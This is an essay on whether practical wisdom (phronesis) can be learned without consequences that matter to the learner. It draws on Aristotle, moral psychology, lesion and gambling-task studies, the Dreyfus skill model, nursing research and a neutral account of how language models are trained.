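# Can practical wisdom be trained without consequences that matter to the learner?

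## What practical wisdom is and what the question asks

Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act well in it. A person who has it can tell when a friend needs the truth and when she mainly needs company. The term "practical wisdom" translates the Greek *phronesis*, and most later writers start from Aristotle's account in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. Philosophers have never agreed on how people acquire this ability. Many of them, and many researchers who study expertise, think people acquire it only if they have something to lose and have to live with their own mistakes.

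That claim used to apply mostly to bringing up children and training professionals. It now also applies to AI, because at least one company says it aims to give its models practical wisdom through training, and it is not obvious that a model loses anything when it gets something wrong. The question is whether a learner can acquire practical wisdom when it has no stakes in its own training, meaning nothing that it stands to gain or lose, or cares about, in how a choice turns out.

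### Knowledge, craft and cleverness

Aristotle called practical wisdom a "reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". He distinguished it from several similar things, including scientific knowledge, which concerns what can be proved and cannot be otherwise. People deliberate about things that could go either way and that they can do something about, so nobody deliberates about the angles of a triangle. As examples of people who lacked practical wisdom, he mentioned Thales and Anaxagoras, two early philosophers who knew remarkable and difficult things but did not know what was to their own advantage.

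General truths about human affairs are not enough either, because action always deals with particular cases. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is good for you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* concludes that circumstances vary too much for any set of rules, however complicated, to settle every practical problem, although Aristotle did think that some acts, such as murder and theft, are always wrong. If such a set of rules existed, we could teach it and would not need to ask how to train judgment.

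Technical skill, which Aristotle calls art, comes closer to practical wisdom, since a craftsman also deals with particular cases. But a craft aims at a product separate from the making, while good action is its own end. Aristotle adds that in a craft, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs by accident, since a sculptor who spoils a statue deliberately may still be a fine sculptor. The reverse is true of practical wisdom, because someone who wrongs a friend deliberately is worse than someone who does it by accident.

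Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, and a swindler can have plenty of it. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good goals, and he concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) reports that Dennis Whitcomb disagrees. He argues that a deeply evil person, or someone too depressed to want a good life, could be wise if they knew how to live well and could advise others.

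If Aristotle is right, a learner must end up caring about good ends to count as wise. A system that gives excellent advice while caring about nothing would be clever and very useful, but not wise. Aristotle's requirement concerns the result of learning, so it leaves open whether the learner must have something at stake while learning. People who say that wisdom requires stakes often confuse the two requirements.

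### Why the young can be mathematicians but not wise

In Book VI, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people become good geometers and mathematicians, but nobody seems to find a young person with practical wisdom. He reasons that practical wisdom concerns particulars as well as universals, and that people become familiar with particulars through experience. The young have little experience, because "it is length of time that gives experience". Mathematics doesn't require this experience because its objects exist by abstraction, so a clever fifteen-year-old can understand what a triangle is as fully as anyone.

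Aristotle speaks in this text of experience and time, and does not mention loss, pain, risk or the learner's own mistakes. The text is probably the most natural one to cite for the view that wisdom has to come from hard experience, but it supports that view less than one might expect.

Aristotle's word for experience is *empeiria*, and he explains elsewhere that many memories of the same thing make up a single experience. By that definition alone, someone could gain experience by watching. Jimenez (2019) argues in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics* that experience gives a person knowledge of particulars, which lets her recognize what sort of situation she is in and find a way through it. On her reading, the right ends come from habituation, which means forming a stable disposition by repeatedly acting and feeling in a certain way. Her best evidence is Aristotle's comparison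 of professional and citizen soldiers. Professionals have experience of battle but lack the good habits that would make them value a noble action for its own sake. Citizen soldiers have those habits but, lacking experience, often need orders from people who know more. Some other scholars, including John McDowell, doubt that the two processes can be separated so cleanly and treat habituation itself as the source of practical wisdom.

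The division matters here because pleasure and pain enter Aristotle's account mainly through habituation. Someone who argues that learners need consequences that matter to them is therefore more likely to find support there than in his remark about young mathematicians.

A defender of stakes could also use Aristotle's remark in the chapter that the young have no conviction about the first principles of philosophy and natural science and "merely use the proper language". Jimenez connects this with a later passage in which Aristotle compares people overcome by passion to actors reciting lines and to beginners in a science, who can string its phrases together but don't yet know it. The comparison will appeal to anyone who suspects that language models only produce the right words. But Aristotle again names time, rather than stakes, as what beginners need for the knowledge to become part of them.

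### A doctor who reassures too early

Suppose an old man comes into hospital with pneumonia. On the second evening his fever drops, and he sits up and eats some soup. His daughter stops a junior doctor in the corridor and asks whether he will be all right. The doctor is eight months out of medical school, tired, and glad to have good news for once. She says he has turned the corner and tells the daughter to go home and sleep. He dies at four in the morning, and the daughter gets there an hour later.

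The treatment was fine, and the doctor would have answered an exam question about relapse correctly, but she failed to see what this conversation called for. *Information-sharing experiences of professionals looking after children with cancer* describes clinicians in a unit in India who consciously avoid early reassurance, because a small improvement may be ordinary fluctuation or a lull in a grave illness. Still, a blanket rule against comfort would not have been enough to guide her. One mother in that unit, told to wait for the test results, answered, "We just need one ray of hope". The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts the ability to notice fear or hurt behind a smiling front among the marks of practical wisdom. A wiser doctor might have noticed that the daughter was deciding whether to leave, and told her that the evening had gone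 well, that the night was uncertain, and that there was a chair by the bed.

Suppose the doctor does better the next time. At least five different things could have taught her.

One is feedback, meaning information about how a choice turned out, whether or not it matters to the learner. Here it is a line in the chart, which the doctor could read without feeling anything. Doctors often don't get even that. *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care* (Malling, Skipper and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 22 junior doctors in Denmark. Several saw a paradox in being expected to learn from errors when they generally never heard what happened to the patient afterwards. Feedback can also mislead. The doctor can learn from the death that her forecast was wrong, but not that her words were hasty. They would have been just as hasty if the old man had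 lived, and the daughter would then have thanked her.

Consequences can also matter to learners because they feel pain, shame, regret or remorse at a bad outcome. One of the Danish doctors spoke of a bad conscience and a pain in the stomach, and complained that nobody can look up how to get over them. In *Residents' responses to medical error*, junior doctors suffered more when the patient did badly and when they thought they were more to blame. This shows that errors distress doctors, but not whether the distress helps them learn.

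She also made the error herself, which this report calls "authorship." A colleague who hears about the case at the morning meeting gets the same information and may feel sad, but he did not say those words. The best-known evidence on doctors and their own errors comes from *Do house officers learn from their mistakes?* (Wu, Folkman and colleagues, 2003, reprinted from 1991). The researchers sent 254 junior doctors in three American training programmes a questionnaire about their worst mistake of the past year. Of the 114 who described one, 31% reported that the patient had died. Doctors who accepted responsibility and discussed the mistake were more likely to report constructive changes. Those who found their institution judgmental reported more defensive changes.

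Every respondent had made the mistake they described, as the questionnaire required, so the study cannot show whether people learn more from their own errors than from someone else's. Respondents differed in how far they accepted responsibility, which Wu and colleagues measured with three items that were not very consistent with one another. The doctors also rated their own improvement. In a companion paper, *How house officers cope with their mistakes*, Wu, Folkman and McPhee (1993) found that those who accepted responsibility made more constructive changes and also suffered more distress. Because accepting responsibility and feeling distress occurred together, the result does not show which of them led to the changes.

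Answerability means having to justify oneself to the people one has affected, and being open to their blame or forgiveness. The daughter may want to know why nobody warned her. Relatives in *Communicating prognostic uncertainty in potential end-of-life contexts* said much the same, and one said "nobody told me so I wasn't prepared". If the doctor faces the daughter, she will learn that the daughter went home because of what the doctor said, which the chart omits. Many doctors never have that conversation. Only 24% of the doctors who answered Wu and colleagues had told the patient or the family about the mistake.

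A story from the Danish groups shows that the person who makes a mistake may not be the one who answers for it. A junior doctor had made an error in treatment and did not know how to tell the patient, so a senior colleague offered to do it. The senior doctor apologized plainly while the junior stood in the corner, by his own account like a naughty schoolboy. Malling and colleagues record that the junior learned a great deal from it, and he learned how to answer for his mistake by watching someone else do it.

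Finally, the doctor accumulates such cases over years. One death after one good evening could easily teach the wrong lesson, such as never to give anyone hope. After forty families, the doctor has seen that some patients who rally recover and others die, and that relatives differ in how many of the numbers they want to hear. In *‘You Also Have to Let People Go’*, a study of how encounters with death shaped medical trainees, qualified doctors emphasized more than students did that families should be told in good time how serious things were. This fits what Aristotle says about experience, but the study had few interviews, and the qualified doctors had also had more of everything else on this list.

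In an ordinary career all five occur together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of another. For example, wise doctors have suffered over their mistakes, but that doesn't show that the suffering made them wise.

### What it is for a consequence to matter

The word "matter" is also ambiguous. A consequence can matter to a learner just by changing the learner, as when the doctor becomes more cautious after the death. It can also matter by being good or bad for the learner. If a consultant who overheard the corridor conversation quietly decides not to recommend the doctor for a post, that is bad for her even if she never finds out, though in that case it teaches her nothing. Finally, a consequence can matter because the learner cares about it. The doctor may grieve for the daughter even though her own career, health and reputation are unaffected.

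Caring about an outcome is different from being affected by it, since people can care about things that will never affect them and be harmed by things they don't care about. People who talk of "having something to lose" usually blur the difference between a doctor who fears a complaint and a doctor who cares about the family. The two doctors might learn quite different lessons from the same night, and the fearful one might learn to say as little as possible.

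If "matter" meant only "change the learner", the answer would obviously be no, because all learning changes the learner. The dispute is about the other two senses, which the word "stakes" covers.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. The result is determined by the model's parameters, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that nobody sets by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it so that it performs better. The training signal is the target or score that guides this adjustment.

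Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word in passages of text. Suppose a passage reads "his fever fell, but by morning he was", and the model gives "better" a probability of 40% and "dead" a probability of 2%. If the next word is "dead", the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that "dead" becomes a little more likely after similar words. Developers repeat this over a large share of what people have written, which exposes the model to many people's accounts of illness.

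In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further to imitate chosen example responses. An experienced physician might write out what she would have told the daughter, and the algorithm then makes that reply and similar ones more probable.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, such as eight answers to the daughter's question. A person or another program scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Engineers often call the score a reward, but the model receives nothing; the score is a number used in the next adjustment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after the initial phase, which includes reinforcement learning, and from extra computation when the model is in use, more than from size alone.

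Suppose one of the eight answers is too rosy and gets a low score. The score changes the model's parameters, and that is the only sense in which the consequence clearly matters to the model. No old man has died, and there is no daughter to face. People still dispute whether anything can be good or bad for a model, or whether a model can care how things go.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is betting that this kind of training can produce judgment anyway. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, and they call part of what they want to cultivate "practical wisdom". Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how the company uses the document in supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's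 *Claude’s new constitution* explains the approach by saying that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways".

### Five positions

Three views make stakes of some kind a requirement.

- On the view that descends from Aristotle, people become good by acting well until they enjoy it and feel shame at doing otherwise, so a learner that could feel neither would never come to want the right things.
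- On a view drawn from the study of expertise, learners get beyond mere competence only if they are emotionally involved in how their choices turn out.
- Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in holding that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it and that the force of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life, which makes wisdom the property of someone with a life to answer for and the capacity for remorse.

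Two others do not.

- Philosophers such as Julia Annas, Matt Stichter and Jason Swartwood treat practical wisdom as a skill or something very like one, comparable in Swartwood's case to the decision-making of expert firefighters, and on that model what a learner chiefly needs is practice with good feedback.
- The approach that Askell and colleagues take with Claude assumes that a capable enough learner can acquire good judgment from explained reasons and well-chosen examples, whether or not it has ever had anything to lose.

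## Learning to be good through pleasure, shame and regret

People who act badly often know better. The junior doctor who sent the daughter home could probably have recited the advice about not reassuring families too early, but she didn't act on it. The case for learning through feeling is strongest in situations like this. Telling someone what is right gives her a belief, but people often act on their desires despite their beliefs. To act well when she is tired or frightened, she has to come to want different things, and information alone rarely changes what people want.

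Feelings also direct attention. A doctor who hates to see a family misled is more likely to notice the daughter reaching for her coat than a doctor who doesn't mind and so has little reason to look. Feelings may therefore supply part of the perception that practical wisdom requires, as well as the motive to act on it.

Aristotle is the main source for this view, but his modern readers disagree about whether people learn to be good through pleasure or through pain. The difference matters here because someone could learn to enjoy good actions without ever making a serious mistake.

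### Burnyeat on pleasure

In *Aristotle on learning to be good*, Burnyeat (1980) tried to explain how practice alone could give someone moral knowledge. He began with Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". Someone has "the that" when she knows that an act is just, or that it is noble, meaning admirable and worth doing for its own sake. She has "the because" when she also understands why it is just or noble.

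At first a parent or teacher tells the child that particular acts are noble and gets her to do them. She takes this on trust. Since no neat rule captures what is noble, she has to pick up a general attitude from scattered cases.

Then, by doing such things, she discovers that what her parents told her is true. In Burnyeat's example, someone says she has learned that it is just to share her belongings. She might mean only that she was taught this, or she might mean that she has come to value sharing and therefore enjoys it. Burnyeat counts only the second as having really learned it for herself. On this account, someone who enjoys a just act because it is just already sees that justice is worth having for its own sake.

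The learner gets explanations last. Burnyeat argued that Aristotle meant his lectures for people who already wanted to act well and enjoyed doing so, and who needed to see that part of their lives in a deeper perspective. The explanations still matter because they correct and complete what the learner sees, and she is not fully virtuous until she has them.

A learner can go through this sequence without doing wrong, suffering for it or answering to anybody. For example, a child might share her toys, be glad she had, and never grab anyone else's. She has to care about how she acts, so she has something at stake, but she need not suffer or lose anything.

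### Curzer on pain

Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, denies that pleasure explains how people come to want virtuous acts for their own sake. This desire is one of five components he finds in Aristotle's account of the virtuous person, who also can tell which acts are virtuous, understands why they are, reliably does them, and has the right feelings. Curzer sees no reason to think that people acquire all five in the same way.

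One of his objections is that Burnyeat's account is circular. Only someone who already values justice for itself can enjoy a just act because it is just, so the enjoyment cannot be the source of that valuing. He also points out that learners mostly don't enjoy acting well. Someone who loves money too much, for example, dislikes spending the right amount. Even virtuous people often find virtue unpleasant, as when a fair parent has to punish a child, and Aristotle conceded that brave acts can bring wounds and death. It is hard to imagine the doctor ever enjoying telling a relative that she doesn't know how the night will go, however good she gets at it.

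Curzer thinks that pain drives moral progress instead. He finds a series of stages in Aristotle, and admits that the reconstruction is somewhat speculative.

1. Most people start out caring about things like pleasure, wealth and honour, and behave well only from fear of punishment. Some of them internalize the punishment and become ashamed of wrongdoing itself. They now want to do what is noble, but don't yet know which acts are noble.
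2. A person at this point does something wrong, someone shows her by argument that it was wrong, and she feels ashamed. This is how she learns which acts are virtuous.
3. She now knows what is right and wants to do it, but her appetites still get the better of her. Afterwards she regrets it, and to avoid the regret she starts acting better, until acting well becomes a habit.
4. Her feelings still pull the wrong way even though she acts well. She regrets the feelings too, and they gradually change.
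5. A teacher explains to her why virtuous acts are virtuous.

Curzer's reading of Aristotle is probably the most useful one available to anyone who thinks that wisdom requires stakes. On this reading, the learner has to commit the wrongs herself and feel bad about them, and at the second stage somebody has to confront her. Curzer's best evidence is Aristotle's remark that people who give in to temptation and regret it can be cured, while self-indulgent people, who have no regrets, are incurable.

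But regret could be a sign that someone is curable without being what cures them. A patient who still has feeling in a crushed foot has better prospects than one who doesn't, but the pain doesn't heal the foot. The fourth stage also looks weak, since many people regret their bad tempers for decades and still keep them.

### Shame before the act

Jimenez sides with Burnyeat in a later book, *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She argues that people start with a slight tendency to love what is noble and that shame develops it. If so, Burnyeat's account is not circular, because a beginner who already loves the noble a little can take a little pleasure in it.

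On her account, shame is a response to failing, or to the prospect of failing, to live up to one's ideals. The doctor could feel ashamed at the thought of the daughter's phone ringing at four in the morning, and the thought could stop her before she spoke. She would then have felt the shame without making the mistake, and nobody would have died alone.

The reviewer is not convinced, because Aristotle held that nature gives people the capacity to acquire virtue but no head start, and he never said that shame produces the love of the noble. In the *Politics* he gave music a role in teaching the young to enjoy decent characters and noble actions, and the reviewer suggests that music alone might be enough. Jimenez allows only that music supplements shame. If the reviewer is right, Aristotle already had a method of moral education in which learners have real feelings, such as being moved by a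 song about a brave man, without losing anything or hurting anyone.

Aristotle also denied that shame is a virtue. He thought a good person never willingly does shameful things, so shame is at most "hypothetically good", meaning that she would be ashamed if she did. Raymond, in *Shame and Virtue in Aristotle*, explains that Aristotle classed shame as a kind of fear of disrepute, closer to a passing feeling than to a settled state, and gave it a role in moral education, though Raymond thinks it has a part in the virtuous person's life too. Roochnik (2015), in *Courage and Shame*, discusses a similar case. Aristotle's citizen soldiers endure deadly danger to win honour and avoid disgrace, but he still refuses to call them truly courageous. So Aristotle seems to have regarded shame mainly as an aid to becoming virtuous.

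### Which part of wisdom needs the cost

Jimenez distinguishes good habits, which supply the right ends, from experience, which supplies knowledge of particulars. Aristotle said the young get little from lectures on ethics because they lack experience and because they follow their passions. People gain experience as they get older, but some follow their passions all their lives.

Learners don't seem to need painful consequences to gain experience. Aristotle's professional soldiers can tell a false alarm from a real attack, and they handle their weapons better than anyone else. Similarly, the doctor could learn how often patients rally and then die by following forty charts, including other doctors' charts, without being distressed by the deaths.

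The professionals' example also counts against the view that having something to lose makes people good. Risking their lives in every real battle had taught them a great deal about fighting, but it hadn't made them brave or taught them what is worth dying for. When they were outnumbered, they were the first to run, while the citizens stayed and died. As Jimenez notes, the professionals feared death more than disgrace.

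So the learner needs feeling only for the part of wisdom concerned with ends. Enjoyment may be enough if Burnyeat is right, but on Curzer's view the learner has to suffer.

A defender of stakes can reply that the two parts are hard to separate in practice. The doctor who doesn't care about families won't look at the daughter's face, so the doctor will never gain the experience that careful looking would have given. I think this is the best reply available. If it's right, caring matters for knowledge of particulars too, but it doesn't follow that the caring has to come from having been hurt.

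### Brain damage in childhood and in adulthood

Whether Aristotle was right is a separate question from what he meant. One way to test his view is to study people whose feelings don't work normally.

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain near the middle, seems to help people connect situations with feelings about them. Adults who damage it usually keep their intelligence and can still state moral rules, but they make very bad decisions in their own lives. However, they had decades of normal moral learning before the damage. If people need feelings to learn right from wrong, and not just to act on what they have learned, damage in infancy should do more harm.

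In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described two people with such damage. A vehicle had run over one of them when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to scolding or physical punishment. She went on to steal, lie and attack people, and by 14 she was in the first of several treatment facilities. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the other patient's brain when he was three months old. He grew up to be a petty thief with large debts who ignored the child he had fathered. Neither showed any guilt or remorse. Both had normal intelligence, college-educated parents who devoted a lot of time to them, and siblings who turned out fine.

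The neurologists compared the two patients, who had suffered the damage in infancy, with adults who had damaged the same region later in life. Few of the more than 25 such adults they had studied stole or were violent, and these adults could still reason about moral problems in the laboratory. The two patients could not, and they treated moral dilemmas mostly as a matter of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do, even though punishment had barely changed their own behaviour.

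In a later study, people said whether they would do what each of 50 short scenarios described. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that people whose injury to this region occurred at 16 or younger were more willing than any other group to break moral rules for their own benefit, such as by harming an annoying boss. Those injured before age five were the most willing. People injured as adults answered much as healthy people did. The researchers suggest that the region lets a child learn from early experience to find selfish acts unpleasant, as when she grabs a toy and another child protests.

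This is good evidence that a brain region involved in feeling matters more for acquiring moral judgment than for keeping it. It is weaker evidence that people injured early fail to acquire it because bad consequences don't hurt them. The 1999 study had only two patients, and they also did badly on puzzles with no moral content that required working out a rule or strategy from repeated feedback. Perhaps they were bad at learning from certain kinds of feedback, whether or not it hurt. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* also raises the possibility that distant parts of the brain need this region in order to develop normally, in which case an early injury could do damage well beyond the place where it occurred.

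The patients in the later study had also learned some morality. They approved of most of the actions that broke a rule to protect someone else, such as lying to save others from physical harm. They seem to have understood that other people's welfare matters, but to have given it too little weight when it conflicted with their own.

People with psychopathy, who typically lack remorse, gave similarly selfish answers to the scenarios. Daniel Tranel, the study's senior author, says their brains usually look normal on a scan and leaves open whether the cause is genetic, environmental or both. The resemblance fits the idea that people who don't mind punishment fail to learn from it. But the scenarios measured what these people approve of as adults, so they can't show how these people came to be that way.

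### The gambling task

According to the Iowa researchers' somatic marker hypothesis, bodily reactions to past outcomes return when a person considers a similar choice and steer her away from bad options, sometimes before she knows why.

They tested it with a card game. The player draws 100 cards, choosing each from one of four decks, and tries to win as much play money as possible. Every card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. Every ten cards from a high-paying deck include $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250, while every ten from a low-paying deck include $250 in losses, for a net gain of $250.

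Healthy players gradually move to the dull decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky card. Patients with ventromedial damage tend to do neither. The two people injured in infancy kept choosing the tempting decks and showed no warning response, although their skin reacted normally to a sudden loud noise.

In 1997 the Iowa group reported that healthy players chose well before they could say which decks were good. If so, their bodily reactions reflected the lesson before they consciously knew it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with detailed questions instead of the original open ones, and found that players knew which decks were better much earlier than the Iowa group had thought. Stocco and Fum (2007) add that the players who knew more also played better. Players who already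 knew which decks were better may not have needed a hunch to guide them.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that this experiment had included no patients and no skin recordings. They also used Maia and McClelland's own finding that players reported the good strategy more reliably than they followed it, and argued that emotion operates in this gap between knowing and doing. Aristotle described a similar gap in people who know the right choice but make another.

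Later researchers combined the detailed questions with skin recordings. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Before then, their skin reacted no differently when they were about to choose from a bad deck than from a good one. It did react more strongly after losses from the bad decks, but only in players who later showed that they understood the game. Perhaps the sting of losing helped them work it out, or perhaps they were paying more attention, which led to both the stronger reactions and the understanding.

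The gambling task is therefore stronger evidence that emotion helps people act on what they know than that they need emotion to learn it. Healthy players learned this with play money, so although they presumably cared about winning, they had very little to lose.

### Learning when nobody gains

Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, came closer to separating feedback from stakes. They tested 28 adults with ventromedial damage, 21 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people. On each trial, participants chose between two unfamiliar symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. The points earned money for the participant in a third of the trials, for a stranger in another third, and for nobody in the rest.

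Healthy people learned better when playing for themselves. Patients with ventromedial damage lost most of that advantage, and learned about as accurately for worthless points as for their own money. Relative to how they did when nobody gained, they also did worse than both other groups when playing for the stranger.

So stakes seem to help a healthy person learn, and this part of the brain seems to be involved. But the patients could learn about as well from feedback that was worth nothing to anyone as from feedback that was worth money to them. The task was also only to learn which symbol usually pays, which is much easier than learning when a frightened relative wants the truth. Someone might need to care in order to learn that, even if she can learn about the symbols without caring.

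### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If understanding a kind of suffering required having felt it, they would be very bad at judging other people's pain.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared people who had never felt pain with ordinary volunteers. Both groups gave similar ratings when they heard descriptions of painful situations, and were about equally likely to infer pain from people's faces. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, the people who had never felt pain gave lower and more variable ratings and were less upset.

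They had evidently learned a great deal about pain from what other people said and showed. But they were weakest when others gave no sign of it, and practical wisdom often depends on noticing what people hide.

Some of the people who could not feel pain managed much better than others. Those with more emotional empathy judged pain to be worse, a relationship that did not appear in the ordinary volunteers. In a 2009 brain-imaging study by the same group, described in The Psychologist, the more empathetic they were, the more the clips activated regions involved in taking another person's perspective. Danziger thought they might be relying on perspective-taking to make up for the missing sensation.

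This counts against the idea that people must have suffered a harm to recognize it, but not against Curzer's view, because people who can't feel a burn can still feel shame and regret. Their success depended on empathy, which suggests that caring about others can partly replace having been hurt.

### From human brains to other learners

Even if better studies proved that human children cannot learn right from wrong without normal feelings, it would not follow that every possible learner needs them. A child who is deaf from birth and is never exposed to a sign language will struggle to acquire any language, so hearing matters to how most children learn to talk. Yet deaf children whose parents sign to them learn a language perfectly well. An injury shows what one kind of system relies on, but another kind may get the same result in a different way.

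Feeling bad about a mistake seems to help a child learn from being corrected. A scolding that doesn't bother a child may have no lasting effect, as apparently happened with the girl whose brain was injured at 15 months. A language model doesn't need pain for this purpose, because the training algorithm adjusts its parameters after a low score whether or not anything hurts. But pain may do other things for a child that a low score doesn't do for a model. A child who is ashamed of grabbing a toy, for example, may later hesitate to cheat a friend. The fact that training adjusts a model's parameters doesn't settle how far correcting one of its answers changes what it does in different situations.

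The pains Curzer describes also depend on learners' starting points, because the pains work by countering appetites learners already have, such as the love of money. A learner without those appetites would have less to overcome, though it might well have other bad tendencies.

None of this undermines Burnyeat's central point, because he was describing what learning consists of as well as what causes it. He thought that loving noble acts is part of having learned that they are noble, just as enjoying music is part of being a music lover. But this requirement, like Aristotle's that the wise be good, concerns what the learner becomes. Someone who came to love good acts without ever having suffered for a bad one would meet it.

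## The claim that expertise requires emotional involvement

Burnyeat and Curzer tried to explain how people come to want the right things. But someone can want the right things and still do them badly, like a funeral guest who tries to comfort the widow by saying that at least it was quick. The best-known argument that learning to do them well also depends on feeling comes from two brothers at Berkeley, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the applied mathematician Stuart Dreyfus.

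Their theory began as work for the US Air Force, where people were arguing about how to train pilots for emergencies. In an interview for *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate* (1996), Hubert told Shields, Dorn and colleagues that neither brother knew anything about pilots. They decided to think about drivers instead and change the words before handing the work in. Stuart asked himself what he had done when he learned to drive and to play chess. The brothers also found harder evidence in Air Force documents. Instructors taught new pilots to scan the instruments in a fixed order, but recordings of the instructors' eye movements showed that they didn't do this themselves.

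### Five stages of learning to drive

Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, starts with a novice, whose instructor gives him rules about things he can recognize without experience. A novice driver, for example, learns to shift into second gear when the speedometer reads ten. If he does this on a hill or with a heavy load, the car stalls.

An advanced beginner has heard enough engines to know when one is racing and when one is straining. He needed those examples because no description could have taught him the sounds. He can now follow looser advice, such as to shift up when the engine races and down when it strains. But he can still learn in a detached frame of mind, like any student who does what the teacher says.

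The learner now notices far more than he can attend to and has no sense of what is important. He becomes competent by choosing a plan, or what the brothers call a perspective, that makes a few things matter and lets him ignore the rest. For example, when he leaves the freeway on a curved ramp, he forgets about gears and thinks about speed. He considers the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, decides he is going too fast, then decides whether to ease off the accelerator or brake.

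A proficient driver approaching a curve in the rain can feel that he is going too fast without working it out, but he still has to decide what to do about it. An expert lifts his foot off the accelerator without deciding to. In ordinary situations he no longer uses rules, and he may be unable to explain what he did.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991), in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, suggested that if acting ethically is a skill, people should learn it the way they learn other skills. They imagined a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks where the child's friend is, the child tells the truth, and the friend dies. The child feels guilty and adopts a better maxim, that one shouldn't lie except when the truth might seriously hurt someone. This maxim sometimes leads to regret too. After enough experience, the grown person tells the truth or lies as the situation requires,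 without consulting a maxim.

### The step after competence

Nobody can give the competent learner a rule for choosing a perspective, because there are more kinds of situation than anyone could list. Before this stage, he could blame a bad result on the rules. Now he feels responsible because the result depends on his own choice, and the work becomes frightening as well as tiring. A competent driver is shaken if he starts to skid, and a chess player at the same stage who has staked everything on attacking the king feels his mistakes in the pit of his stomach.

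The junior doctor in the corridor was in much the same position. She had no rule for deciding what sort of conversation she was having. She took it as a chance to comfort a worried relative, so the soup and the falling temperature seemed important and the daughter's plans for the night did not. If she had taken it as a conversation about whether the daughter should leave, she would have noticed different things.

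According to the Dreyfus brothers, a competent learner can retreat to the safety of rules and stay merely competent, or he can let himself care how his choices turn out. If he cares, his good and bad feelings strengthen the perspectives that worked and weaken the ones that failed, until a suitable perspective occurs to him without his choosing it. Stuart Dreyfus wrote that proficiency seems to develop "if, and only if" the learner takes in experience in this way. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) repeats the claim.

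Stuart argues that a beginner's feelings affect only his motivation, since he is following someone else's rules. He may care about the outcome, but he has no emotional investment in the choice of how to see the situation until he has to make it himself. This is Stuart's answer to the possible objection that beginners are the ones who need enthusiasm, while experts need cool heads.

The emotional involvement that counts for Stuart is taking responsibility for one's choices, good and bad, and replaying them in one's mind step by step. He excludes enthusiasm, the fear of looking foolish and the thrill of winning. He adds that the learner should let the choices sink in without analysing them, which would surprise researchers who study deliberate practice, meaning effortful work on particular weaknesses.

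A doctor who fears a complaint may feel very distressed but never replay the conversation, while another might go over it line by line and learn a lot with only mild discomfort. If people learn mostly from the replaying, they may need much less distress than the talk of remorse suggests. The model also doesn't require a disaster or anyone to answer to, since a driver alone on a ramp can learn from a skid that harms nobody.

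Stuart thought that feeling was essential to expertise. He wrote that chess machines can achieve their goal but, as the philosopher John Haugeland once remarked, when it comes to winning "they do not give a damn." In his account, people care about success and failure because they have bodies and emotions, and this caring takes them beyond competence.

### Nurses who kept their distance

The main evidence comes from nursing. Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher, applied the model to her profession in a 1984 book. Stuart Dreyfus reports her finding that trainees stop developing unless they stay emotionally involved and accept both the joy of good work and the remorse of mistakes. Those who stay detached eventually burn out from trying to keep track of all the rules and details that modern medicine requires. Hubert similarly told the interviewers that some nurses find it too painful to face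 their failures, so they treat the job like a business and never get past competence. He said that those who get involved can become experts, and the job then becomes less stressful because they usually know what to do.

In *Expertise in Nursing Practice*, Benner, Tanner and Chesla describe a larger study from 1988 to 1994. They interviewed 130 nurses from eight American hospitals, most of whom worked in intensive care. Of the nurses, 25 had less than a year of experience, 35 had between two and five years, and 70 had at least five years. Supervisors had identified 44 of the most experienced group as experts and the other 26 as safe but less than exemplary. The nurses met three times in groups of four to six with similar experience, where they told stories about recent patients and asked each other questions. The researchers also watched 48 of the nurses at work for three periods of two to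 four hours each.

One expert nurse described a man with a failing heart who had come through bypass surgery. She had met his family in the waiting room before he came back from the operation. He improved enough to sit up in bed and talk to her about his grandson, but then a lung collapsed and he declined. The family agreed that the staff should not try to resuscitate him, and felt guilty about it. Remembering him sitting up in bed, the nurse told the family that he had got as well as his heart allowed and that they had done everything they could.

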